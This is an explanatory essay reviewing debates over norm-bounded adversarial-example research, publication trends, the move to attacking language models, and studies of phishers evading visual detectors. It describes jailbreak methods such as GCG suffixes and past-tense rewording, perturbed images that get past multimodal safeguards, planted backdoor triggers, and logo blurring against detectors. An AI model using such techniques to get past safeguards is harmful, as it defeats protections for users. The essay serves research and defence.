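In a 2019 essay for general readers on why adversarial examples matter, the machine-learning researcher Catherine Olsson distinguished an unsolved research problem from a real-world threat model. Nobody knows how to build an image classifier that small perturbations can't fool, and that is a research problem whether or not anyone wants to attack the classifier. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini makes a similar point about a picture of a cat that a classifier mistakes for guacamole. He says the mistake is not a real threat, but thinks it points to something fundamental about all machine-learning models.

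Defenders of the standard problem can accept most of the relevance critique. They argue that a model has to resist small changes before it can resist larger ones, and that a fixed budget makes results comparable. They also argue that the failures show how differently models and people see, and that researchers who can't solve a bounded problem have little hope of solving an unbounded one. These arguments are independent, and some are much stronger than others.

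### Resistance to small changes as a precondition

Let A(x) be the set of images within the budget around an image x, and let B(x) be everything a real attacker could submit in its place. If B contains A, the real attacker can copy anything the standard attacker does, so for any classifier

$$\text{accuracy against } B\ \le\ \text{accuracy against } A$$

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, accept that robustness within a norm doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks. But they think a model without it will "almost certainly" fail against realistic attacks too. For example, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues got 45.8% of images right under a twenty-step attack. An attacker who may also crop and rotate the images can still use that attack, and so can hold the network to 45.8% or less. In *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness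 Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues call robustness within a norm a minimal requirement for using models where security is critical.

Critics such as Gilmer and colleagues use the same logic. They treat it as a warning sign when a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. The stronger attacker could always imitate the weaker one, so the test must have been flawed.

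The inequality depends on B containing A, and often it doesn't. Mangal and colleagues concede that the standard threat model, besides being too weak, is also too strong, because it gives the attacker complete control over the input. A person standing in front of a camera can't raise one pixel by 8/255 and lower its neighbour by the same amount. Even an attacker who can submit exact pixel values may be unable to find the right ones with a few queries to an unknown model. Where the budget is large enough to change an image's true label, as it is for some MNIST digits, a model shouldn't resist every permitted change.

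If B contains A but attackers never use small changes, the inequality still holds but doesn't help much in choosing a defence. For example, one filter for pirated boxing matches might recognise cropped and re-filmed streams but fail on tiny perturbations, while another does the reverse. Neither is robust in the worst case, but pirates who crop and re-film will get past only the second. Small changes begin to matter if the defender blocks the easier methods and the pirates look for a new one. The necessity argument is therefore about guarantees against every possible attacker, and a system that cropping still defeats is far from offering such a guarantee.

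Robustness to small changes being necessary also doesn't mean that researchers should work on it first. A classifier that withstood every change that preserves an image's content would also withstand the small ones. Starting with the small ones can instead produce a model that fails against other changes, such as the MNIST model with 0% accuracy against altered backgrounds.

There is a version of the argument that needs no attacker at all. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would reveal the failure with probability

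$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6}\approx 0.001$$

or just under 0.1%. An attack searches for the failure directly, and if a strong attack can't find one, ordinary bad luck probably won't either. Olsson adds that a search for mistakes can happen without anyone intending it, for example when a company tests thousands of inputs and keeps whichever get the most clicks.

This is a good reason to study worst cases, but a weaker reason to study norm-bounded ones. Fog and a tilted camera change an image by more than the bound allows, and a process that selects for clicks isn't limited to changes of 8/255 per pixel. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer and others, 2019) gives some evidence that errors under small adversarial perturbations and errors under random noise have the same underlying cause. If that is right, progress on one should bring progress on the other.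 But researchers could then measure error on noisy images instead, which is far easier to compute, and the paper recommends that they do.

### What a fixed budget makes possible

Carlini and colleagues want even researchers with no interest in security to make refutable claims. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, still makes this argument. It acknowledges that its norms are imperfect models of human perception, but uses them because they make the threat model mathematically explicit.

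Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally specify the obvious alternative to a norm, which is whether two images look alike to people. A second network could be trained to judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both it and the classifier, and then any certificate that relied on the judge would be worthless. A norm avoids this problem. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy on clean images is a lower bound on accuracy against every attacker who stays within the budget. The proof assumes that images of different classes are at least 2ε apart and that the true label never changes within ε of an image. Roughly the same assumption failed for MNIST at budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, but it is much more plausible for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

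Research on large language models shows how hard attacks and defences are to evaluate without a perturbation budget. "Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress" (Rando, Zhang et al., 2026) compares this research with work on image classifiers. One of its cases is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but evaluating a jailbreak requires deciding whether the text is harmful. Early papers searched the reply for fixed phrases, and later ones used another language model as a judge. Many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it's harmless. A defence that filters outputs with something similar to the judge can also score almost perfectly while missing everything the judge misses.

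Leo Schwinn and colleagues, in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe a useful check that researchers lost in moving from image classifiers to language models. An attacker with no limit on how much they can change an image can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so every classifier should fail. If a defence still appears to hold, the evaluation is broken. Attackers of language models already have no limit on what they type, yet automated attacks often fail even against undefended models, while people succeed by hand. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

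Schwinn and colleagues want some researchers to work on deliberately narrow tasks. One is to make a model produce slurs, which are easier to detect than harm in general. In another, developers train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger, so the attacker has an exact goal and everyone knows in advance that a successful prompt exists. They present this work as a complement to realistic testing, and they take seriously the main objection, which is that researchers who studied only the narrow tasks might never look for some jailbreaks that work. For example, people, not automated attacks, discovered that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models at the time.

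The history of the image problem counts against this argument, because a precise definition did not produce reliable measurements. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences whose reported robustness later attacks had shown to be too high. Schwinn and colleagues put the later total at over 50, and blame much of the lack of progress on a narrow focus on benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation. Supporters of the argument can fairly reply that we know about these failures only because the claims were precise enough to refute. But on that account, the fixed budget helps researchers expose bad defences more than it helps them find good ones.

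Does measurability justify the amount of work as well as its existence? I don't think the argument stretches that far. 

Measurability is a reason for a field to have at least one problem of this kind, but not for many people to work on it, because a shared benchmark is useful however few people are refining it. Progress can also be measured on problems that don't use pixel norms. Mangal and colleagues describe work that bounds the parameters of a rotation instead of the change to each pixel, and Gilmer and colleagues proposed testing on kinds of transformation held back from training. Even people who consider robustness vital can think that the area has enough researchers. The essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that most plans for aligning AI depend on robustness, yet rates it low on neglectedness and low to medium on tractability.

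### Features that people cannot see

The argument that adversarial examples help researchers understand models depends least on attackers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that small perturbations work because they alter patterns that predict the label but that people can't see.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change:

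$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs is robust if an attacker can shift it by only 0.1, because its correlation with the label stays at 0.9. Another feature might have a correlation of 0.2 and be open to shifts of 0.5. It helps on ordinary images, but under attack its correlation falls to −0.3 and it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use both features.

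To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 image, they picked a wrong class by a fixed rule, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network choose that class, and relabelled the image to match. For example, every dog image might be perturbed so that the network classified it as a cat, then labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

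"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) describes training a new classifier on images that had been perturbed to fool an existing one and then given the wrong labels it produced. A dog perturbed to be classified as a cat, for example, was labeled "cat". The new classifier scored 43.7% on ordinary, correctly labeled images, where guessing gives 10%. If it had learned what dogs look like, it would have called real dogs cats and scored close to zero. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, which made the visible content uninformative rather than misleading, the score was 63.3%. Training on the original data gave 95.3%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

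"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" built a new training set by adjusting the pixels of unrelated images until an adversarially trained network represented each one internally in the same way as a given training image. This removed most of the patterns that the robust network ignored. Ordinary training on the new images, without adversarial examples, produced a classifier with considerable robustness, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data and not only on the training method. This also explains why perturbations transfer between networks, since networks that learn from the same data are likely to pick up the same patterns. Among five network designs, those that learned more from a set of images perturbed towards another class and labelled as that class were also easier to fool with perturbations computed on the network used to make the set.

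The experiment with wrong labels depends on the norm bound, which kept the perturbations too small to alter the visible content. Whatever the second classifier learned about real cats therefore had to come from changes that people can't see, and this inference holds whether or not any attacker exists.

It is less clear how much the account explains. In a published exchange, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant to deny that adversarial examples can also be bugs, only to claim that fixing the bugs wouldn't be enough. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still treats the two kinds separately. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the philosophical question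 of whose failure this is, and asks whether people would use these features in their own judgements if they could perceive them.

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks raised a broader objection in the same exchange. They saw the result as a special case of the familiar problem that models rely on superficial patterns and fail when those patterns change. Other researchers had shown this without any attack, by filtering photographs until only fine detail remained. The filtered images look plain grey to a person, but a model trained on them reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet. Gilmer and Hendrycks also pointed out that adversarial training had reduced accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. They argued that such training replaces one set of superficial patterns with another, and that researchers should define robustness more broadly and use harder, more varied tests.

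Engstrom and colleagues fully agreed that norm-bounded perturbations are a very small part of what models should withstand. They replied that they were studying the mismatch between models and people, and that invisible patterns of other kinds would only strengthen their case. That is a reasonable defence of their experiments, but a much weaker one of a paper that raises robust accuracy by a percentage point without explaining why. Carlini wrote bluntly in his slides for *Attacks That Matter* (2021), "I don't care if a defense is robust." He cares whether researchers learn something new.

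### If the bounded problem is too hard

Rando and colleagues describe robustness to norm-bounded perturbations as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade. They conclude that if researchers can't make progress on carefully scoped, formal problems, there is little hope for the vaguer ones involving language models. They therefore recommend well-defined sub-problems for scientific work, and give the norm-bounded problem as an example of how defining a problem this way can help.

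Rando and colleagues discuss several views that compete with theirs, including one that progress looks slow because the field has finally turned to real security. On this view, the norm-bounded problem was always a simplified proxy, studied because it was hard enough to drive progress and necessary for real robustness. Researchers could have set similar limits for language models, such as restricting jailbreaks to a prefix of fixed length, but mostly chose not to. Rando and colleagues don't rebut this view directly. Their recommendation implies that the choice was a mistake for scientific work, but that demonstrations of clear and immediate harm remain valuable without a formal definition.

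Another view is that jailbreaks may be easier to stop than adversarial images. A classifier has to label guacamole as guacamole and never give a cat that label, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, so even a ban on certain outputs is hard to define and check. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that average resistance has improved but the worst case has barely changed.

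The difficulty argument works when the harder problem contains the easier one under the same rules. If no fixed classifier can withstand changes of 8/255, none can withstand those changes plus rotations. But the standard problem, though simple to state, is unusually hard for the defender, who must label every image correctly while the attacker has the model's parameters and unlimited attempts. A company that runs a chatbot, by contrast, can refuse requests, limit attempts, ban accounts and put filters around the model. Schwinn and colleagues note that filters on inputs and outputs have given strong results for language models, although early detectors of adversarial images mostly failed. The failure on images is therefore good evidence of how hard it is to make a model robust on its own, but much weaker evidence about whether a whole system can be secure enough. Rando and colleagues accept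 that layered defences protect users, but worry that outsiders can't test such systems properly and that some of the apparent safety may come from secrecy.

### What still divides the two sides

By this point the two sides agree on a good deal. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to present small-perturbation work as machine learning instead of security. Rando and colleagues want every paper to state whether it is about real vulnerabilities or scientific understanding, and readers to judge it accordingly. Florian Tramèr, who had wondered whether the problem was over-studied, co-wrote *Position*. That is consistent with his earlier doubt, since the paper recommends new formal problems for language models and doesn't ask for more papers on CIFAR-10.

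Defenders and critics disagree about the value of another paper on norm-bounded examples. Defenders expect its lessons to carry over to other kinds of attack or to a general understanding of neural networks. Critics think the methods optimise one score and fail outside it, and would rather the next researcher worked on rotations, fog or a real content filter. Which view is right depends on what the work has contributed elsewhere and what the same researchers could have learned by studying something else. The arguments that solving the problem is necessary and that progress on it can be measured don't settle the disagreement, because they hold no matter how many papers have already been written.

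Defenders of the problem treat the lack of a solution as a reason to continue, since solving harder problems presumably depends on solving this one, while critics think years of slow progress suggest that it was a poor choice of proxy. The defenders' argument could justify continuing indefinitely, because each further year without a solution makes the problem look more fundamental. To avoid this, defenders have to say in advance what the work should have taught us by a given date, even if the problem is still unsolved then.

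## How much research stayed with small perturbations after 2018

Gilmer and colleagues had found well over fifty papers on the standard norm-bounded problem when they published their critique in July 2018. The related literature now includes many thousands of papers, but most available counts cover far more than norm-bounded work.

### Counting the papers

Nicholas Carlini kept the best-known tally, a running list of arXiv preprints on adversarial examples. His reading guide (Carlini 2018), last updated in November 2019, links to it as a list of "1000+" papers. The list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which introduces a continuation of it. The continuation had added another 2,806 by 1 September 2026.

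If the list had about 1,000 papers in late 2019, Carlini added about 180 a month over the next six years. The list's continuation has added about 240 a month, with 226 in August 2026. These figures suggest that the field isn't shrinking, but it's much less clear which field they cover.

A program chooses the papers for the continuation. It scores each new paper by its words, giving most weight to words that are frequent in that paper and rare elsewhere. It then converts the score into a probability that the paper belongs on a list like Carlini's. Papers with a probability of at least 40% go on the page. In a test on papers held back from training, the program had an AUC of 0.998, which means a randomly chosen paper from the list outscored a randomly chosen paper from outside it 99.8% of the time.

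That ranking is excellent, but it doesn't show how many papers pass the 40% threshold by mistake. If 2,000 of 100,000 new papers belong on the list, and 1% of the rest also pass the threshold, the list gains 980 papers that shouldn't be there. Some entries for August 2026 look like mistakes, such as a paper on detecting a common attack on website databases (73%) and one on detecting machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil (71%).

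A bigger difficulty is that Waseda University's list covers so many subjects. Besides perturbed images, it includes jailbreaks, poisoned documents, clothing that hides people from cameras, and attacks on robots. Even among the 22 papers that scored 95% or more in August, five deal with network intrusion, malware, time series, financial fraud and hallucinations in language models. Raising the threshold wouldn't separate out the norm-bounded work, because a defence against several norms at once scored 82%, the same as an attack on software that clicks on things on a screen, and a paper on adversarial training with rare classes scored only 59%. The program learned from Carlini's list, so his list was presumably mixed too.

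This affects the trend as well as the total, because the other subjects have grown at their own pace. Backdoors are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training, so that the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defences, found that researchers proposed very few defences before 2020 and many more from 2021 onward. A list that includes backdoors would have grown in those years even if norm-bounded work had not.

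*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can break published defences, gives a narrower count. The researchers crawled 612,495 arXiv papers from the previous ten years, filtered them with a simple word-based classifier, and used GPT-4o to pick out those that might be about defending against adversarial examples. That left 1,652 papers, about an eighth of the number on Carlini's list.

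Those papers cover only defences, so attack papers have to be added. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) identified more than 400 papers from three years of six leading venues. About 74% of the papers in machine-learning venues dealt with defence, compared with 40% in computer-vision venues. If the share on arXiv is between those figures, 1,652 defence papers imply a total of roughly 2,200 to 4,100. This estimate is crude because leading venues may not resemble arXiv, GPT-4o may have missed papers, and the total still includes attacks on text and sound. But it suggests that papers on adversarial examples in the narrow sense may be a minority of the 13,697.

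Counting norm-bounded work directly would require sorting papers by threat model. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019) came fairly close. It covered 66 attack papers, 28 of them about image classification, and for 33 of the 66 it recorded how the attack measured the size of a change. Among the attacks on image classifiers, 70% used the l2 norm, 45% l-infinity, 20% l0 and 10% l1 (the sum of the absolute changes). The percentages add up to more than 100 because some attacks used several norms. So norms were the usual measure in 2019, at least in the papers a survey would select. There seems to be no similar study for later years, and no yearly count of norm-bounded papers alone.

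The number of norm-bounded papers is easy to confuse with their share of the field. Suppose researchers wrote 500 norm-bounded papers in one year out of 1,000 on attacks of every kind, and 600 out of 3,000 a few years later. The share would have fallen from 50% to 20%, and someone who goes to conferences would probably say that the field had moved on, even though researchers were writing more norm-bounded papers than before. The relevance critique is partly about wasted effort, and the absolute number is the better measure of that. The share is more informative about what the field regards as important.

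### The peak in 2021

The best evidence on timing comes from Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), whose paper *FRAME* presents a method for estimating which attacks are a concern for a given system. To get attack success rates, they searched academic databases for papers on attacking machine-learning systems. They kept papers published from 2010 onward in a fixed list of high-impact conferences and journals, then used a language model to extract the details of each attack.

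Computer vision accounts for 56% of the selected papers and cybersecurity for 21%. The number of computer-vision papers rose sharply from 2017 and peaked in 2021. During that period, they outnumbered cybersecurity papers three to one and natural-language papers ten to one.

These numbers don't isolate norm-bounded work either, since the dataset also covers data poisoning and attacks on privacy. But more than 80% of the records involve attacks that make a model give wrong answers, so most of the computer-vision papers are probably about adversarial examples of some kind. The extraction had an average accuracy of 0.8 in a manual check of 50 records. The restriction to high-impact venues is a more serious limit. If leading conferences lost interest in small perturbations after 2021 and researchers published elsewhere, Shapira and colleagues would find a decline even if the total number of papers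 had not fallen.

A peak near the end of a series can also be an artefact. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the works cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by the widest margin in 2021, and both counts fall after 2022. Zhang attributes the fall to citation lag, since reviews take time to write and publish and so miss recent work. This explanation fits *FRAME* less well, because its papers came from database searches instead of citations.

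Research on tabular data, such as loan applications and records of network traffic, followed a similar course. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers that proposed new attacks on tabular models. The number of papers per year rose from 2018 to a peak in 2021 and then levelled off. With only 53 papers over seven years, a handful could have moved the peak, so I wouldn't put much weight on this series alone.

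The comparison with tabular data is still useful because researchers in that area paid a good deal of attention to realism. A norm fits their problem badly, since changing "employed" to "unemployed" on a loan application alters only one value but may be a good reason for the bank to change its decision. An attacker also can't change a date of birth, or report a total debt that doesn't match the individual debts. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that feasibility was the most common practical concern, and 23 papers examined whether an attacker could really produce the altered input. If the 2018 critique had caused the decline in image research, we might expect tabular research to have kept growing, since much of it already did what the critics wanted. Instead, research on both peaked in the same year, which points to a broader cause.

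The critique by Gilmer and colleagues may have influenced individual researchers, but it did not stop research on adversarial examples in images from growing. Three years later, in August 2021, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* described the area as "more active than ever".

### Norm-bounded papers from 2026

Researchers were still publishing on the standard problem in July 2026. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) criticised the practice of testing defences at a single perturbation budget, as RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of defended models, does. For example, a model with a robust accuracy of 60% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255 would rank above a model with 55% and 30% at the smaller budget, but below it at the larger one. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places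 in the ranking.

They propose scoring each defence over the whole range of perturbation budgets. At each budget, they take the best robust accuracy among the tested defences and measure how far each defence falls short of it. They also choose combinations of attacks for the l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity norms that find small perturbations with limited computation. Their l2 combination did at least as well as the standard set of attacks on 12 of 13 defences. These methods make measurement more accurate, but they still measure performance on the standard problem.

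In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat studied attacks with a limit on the sum of all changes. With an ℓ1 budget of 4, an attacker can change four colour values by the full range or about 128 values by 8/255 each. Existing attacks tend to make large changes to a few values. The researchers also capped the change to any one value and found that the attacks rarely needed the large changes. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, a cap of 32/255 or less kept a median of 97% of the original success rate.

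Shirian and colleagues cite the 2018 critique and acknowledge that people have questioned the norm as a model of security. They also credit the norm with making results reproducible and comparable. So at least some researchers who still use the norm know the objection and have a reason to continue.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, worked on a defence. Their classifier compares an image with a typical example of each class, after a neural network has converted both into a more convenient list of numbers. Suppose the comparison tolerates any shift of up to ε in the converted image, and the network never enlarges the distance between two nearby images by more than a factor of L. The whole system then tolerates any change to the original image of up to

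$$\epsilon_{\text{image}}=\frac{\epsilon}{L}$$

With ε = 1 and L = 4, for example, the limit is 0.25. Khan and colleagues train the network to keep L small by adding random noise to images and penalising the network whenever the converted image moves too far. On MNIST, the model kept 52.9% accuracy under attack with an l-infinity budget of 0.20, where ordinary models almost completely failed. The training only checks L on random samples, so the formula doesn't give a guarantee in practice, as the researchers acknowledge.

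Khan and colleagues mention medical imaging and autonomous driving in their introduction, but their experiments use handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet. Gilmer and colleagues had complained about this kind of gap between motivation and experiment. But Khan and colleagues also want to build models whose decisions people can interpret, a goal that doesn't depend on finding a real attacker.

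Research continues even on the most extreme form of the l0 problem. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (October 2026) covers attacks that change one pixel or a few. The review analysed 32 studies in detail and judged most of them methodologically strong but dependent on a narrow range of datasets.

### What researchers proposed instead

Several people who doubted the standard problem tried to offer a better one. In September 2018, two months after the critique, Tom Brown and colleagues, including Goodfellow, Carlini and Olsson, proposed the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest. A defender would submit a classifier that distinguished birds from bicycles and could abstain when its confidence was low. An attacker could submit any image that people agreed was clearly one or the other. The attacker did not have to start from an existing image or stay within a norm bound. The defence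 would fail if it made a single confident mistake.

This removed most of the rules that the critics disliked, but it gave up automatic scoring, since people had to check that each image was unambiguously a bird or a bicycle. The organisers planned to start with a warm-up against a fixed set of attacks and open the prize contest once defenders could withstand them. The prize contest seems never to have opened.

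The idea of unrestricted attacks has outlasted the contest. The August 2026 entries in Waseda University's list include two papers with "unrestricted" in their titles, one about attacking robots. Both use diffusion models, a type of image generator that didn't exist in practical form in 2018. These papers show that researchers took up part of the proposal, mostly the attacker's side.

Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi made a more conservative proposal, published in 2021. They kept the starting image and the budget but replaced the norm with a distance meant to match human perception. Both images go through a neural network φ, and the distance is how much the network's internal responses differ:

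$$d(x,x')=\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|_2\le\epsilon$$

Unlike an lp norm, this distance can stay small when the whole picture shifts slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained classifiers against attacks within this limit and tested them on five kinds of attack that they hadn't used in training. Against the worst of the five, their best model's accuracy was more than double that of the next best model. Gilmer and colleagues had recommended this kind of test.

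Others have since produced certificates for perceptual distances. Khan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein on CIFAR-10, with 80.3% accuracy on clean images and 40.5% certified accuracy. An adversarially trained network in the same comparison had 9.8% accuracy under attack. These certificates are open to Mangal and colleagues' objection that an attacker might also fool the network that judges similarity. They also still assume a given starting image, so they don't address the test-set attack.

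Shirian and colleagues list further alternatives to the standard problem, including combinations of several norms, rotations and shifts, distances based on moving brightness from one pixel to another, and tests on distortions the defender hasn't seen. No single alternative attracted enough researchers for its scores to become the ones everybody reported, perhaps partly because there were so many to choose from.

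The US defence research agency DARPA had the money to push for a wider approach. In 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme to develop defences against broad classes of attack and test them in realistic scenarios. Its most prominent public products were software for running evaluations, a dataset of photographed adversarial patches and teaching material. A patch is a printed pattern that an attacker can put into a scene. It can be as visible as the attacker likes, so this part of the programme went beyond small perturbations.

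The programme supported work on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library. Shapira and colleagues consider the library valuable but too focused on isolated technical tests to show whether an attack is feasible against a deployed system. The programme's teaching material included a course by Google researchers on evaluating defences, and *AutoAdvExBench* later used 24 of the course's defences as exercises for language models. These results were useful, but they did not replace the standard problem, and researchers kept publishing norm-bounded papers while the funding lasted.

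### The move to language models

In July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Andy Zou and colleagues published GCG, a method that uses gradients to find a string of characters which, added to a harmful request, makes a language model comply. Carlini was a co-author, as was Zico Kolter, who had helped to develop randomised smoothing. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) examined 932 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 on attacking language models and related subjects, and found that 376 of them mentioned GCG.

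That is about 22 papers a month. This figure can't be compared directly with the 240 a month on the continuation of Carlini's list, because the continuation includes language-model papers too. The 932 papers come from a database run by the company Promptfoo, which doesn't publish its criteria for including a paper, so the full literature is probably larger.

The speed of the shift towards language models is clearer than its size. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), which analysed attacks recorded from 2013 to 2023, found that attacks on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, surged in 2023, particularly attacks on GPT models. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of large language models, found that the share of arXiv papers about these models grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2025. Research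 on their limitations grew even faster, and on arXiv it shifted towards topics including security risks and alignment.

A new literature on attacking language models formed within about a year of ChatGPT's release, whereas image research kept growing for three years after Gilmer and colleagues questioned it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the critics, because they asked researchers to justify or give up an existing problem, and researchers could start attacking ChatGPT without giving up anything. Newcomers could account for a large increase in language-model papers while the older group carried on as before.

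Some evidence exists about individuals, but not enough to say what share of the field moved. Like Carlini and Kolter, Tramèr was working on language models by 2026, when he co-wrote the paper that criticised progress in attacking and defending them. Edoardo Debenedetti led the development of AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark for attacks on language models that use tools. In the same year, he, Carlini and Tramèr published a paper on attacking ordinary classifiers. Researchers usually compared such attacks by the total number of queries. The three argued that this was misleading, because most systems where security matters exist to filter out bad content, and an attacker who gets caught faces worse consequences than one who doesn't.

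Alongside their work on chatbots, these researchers still studied adversarial examples in images, but they now asked what an attack would cost a real attacker, which was close to what the critique had recommended. Others stayed with the standard problem. Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, who had helped devise the 2013 attack on PDF classifiers, co-wrote the July 2026 paper on ranking defences.

Research on small perturbations also moved into the new field, along with some of the researchers. Many language models now accept pictures, and an attacker can alter a picture to get past the model's safeguards. Iyer and colleagues sorted attacks into 507 types and put 126 distinct attacks under perturbed images alone, enough that they recommend splitting the category. Someone who had spent years perturbing images could therefore start working on language models without changing methods much. A count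 that treats image perturbations and language models as separate subjects would miss this overlap.

Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that interest in foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks, may have drawn attention away from attacks on tabular data. Interest in language models could plausibly explain the decline in image research from 2023 onward, but not why computer-vision papers peaked in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. If the peak is real, something else had already slowed the growth of image research, and language models then gave researchers who were ready to leave an obvious alternative.

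## What attackers and security practitioners do

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had to argue from hypothetical scenarios because little was known about how people attack deployed classifiers. Since then, a few companies have shared records with researchers, and people who build machine-learning systems have answered surveys about what an outsider can do to those systems. Attackers do try to evade classifiers and often succeed, but researchers who looked for criminals using norm-bounded perturbations have not found any.

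### Phishing pages that confused a detector

In July 2022, at a seminar on machine-learning security, several people from industry said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) investigated whether this was true in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or from an attacker computing gradients.

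They then asked a security company for records from its phishing detector. A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website to steal passwords. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how one such commercial detector works. Neural networks compare a page's appearance with the real pages of many brands. If a page strongly resembles a brand's page without being identical to it, the detector treats it as phishing. It lets pages with a weak resemblance pass and queues anything in between for staff to inspect. A phisher therefore wants a page that people will mistake for PayPal's but that the networks rate as a weak match.

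In July 2022, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers picked 100 of the others and worked out what the phishers had done. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of a case in a public catalogue of attacks on AI, reports that the phishers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped it on 20 and left it out on 13. The counts for all eleven tactics add up to 147, so some pages used more than one. Blurring a logo doesn't require a gradient, and removing one changes its pixels by far more than 8/255. Even so, other parts of the company's system caught the pages that the visual model could not confidently classify.

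The study covered only pages about which the detector was unsure, so it cannot rule out the use of highly effective adversarial examples. Those would make the detector confidently wrong, and the pages would have passed without entering the queue.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoid part of this problem in a later study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They collected about 451,000 phishing pages from addresses that security companies, banks and internet providers had reported, ran seven detectors on them, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Phishers had exploited weaknesses in how the detectors process a page, for instance by removing the login form, or had used simple tricks such as recolouring a logo. Some had also made logos or whole pages that the networks represented much like harmless ones. These come closest to academic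 adversarial examples, although a phisher could find a suitable logo by trial and error. Ji and colleagues also computed small perturbations that fooled several detectors. Phishers could presumably have done the same, but cruder methods were already working.

Phishers also have to fool the person who opens the page, but they can do this without keeping their changes small in any lp norm. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested how well 470 people recognised phishing pages. Half judged ordinary phishing pages mixed with legitimate ones, and the other half judged pages altered to evade a detector. The pages that real phishers had altered were easier to recognise than ordinary phishing, so crude evasion loses the phisher some victims. But the researchers also made four kinds of altered page themselves, and three fooled people about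 as often as unaltered phishing. People noticed added typos and tended to overlook a new background image, although the background changed far more of the page.

These participants knew that they were looking for phishing, but Draganovic and colleagues did not mention phishing to their 126 participants. Some evasive pages in their study deceived almost everyone, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others.

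### Spam filters and an evasion contest

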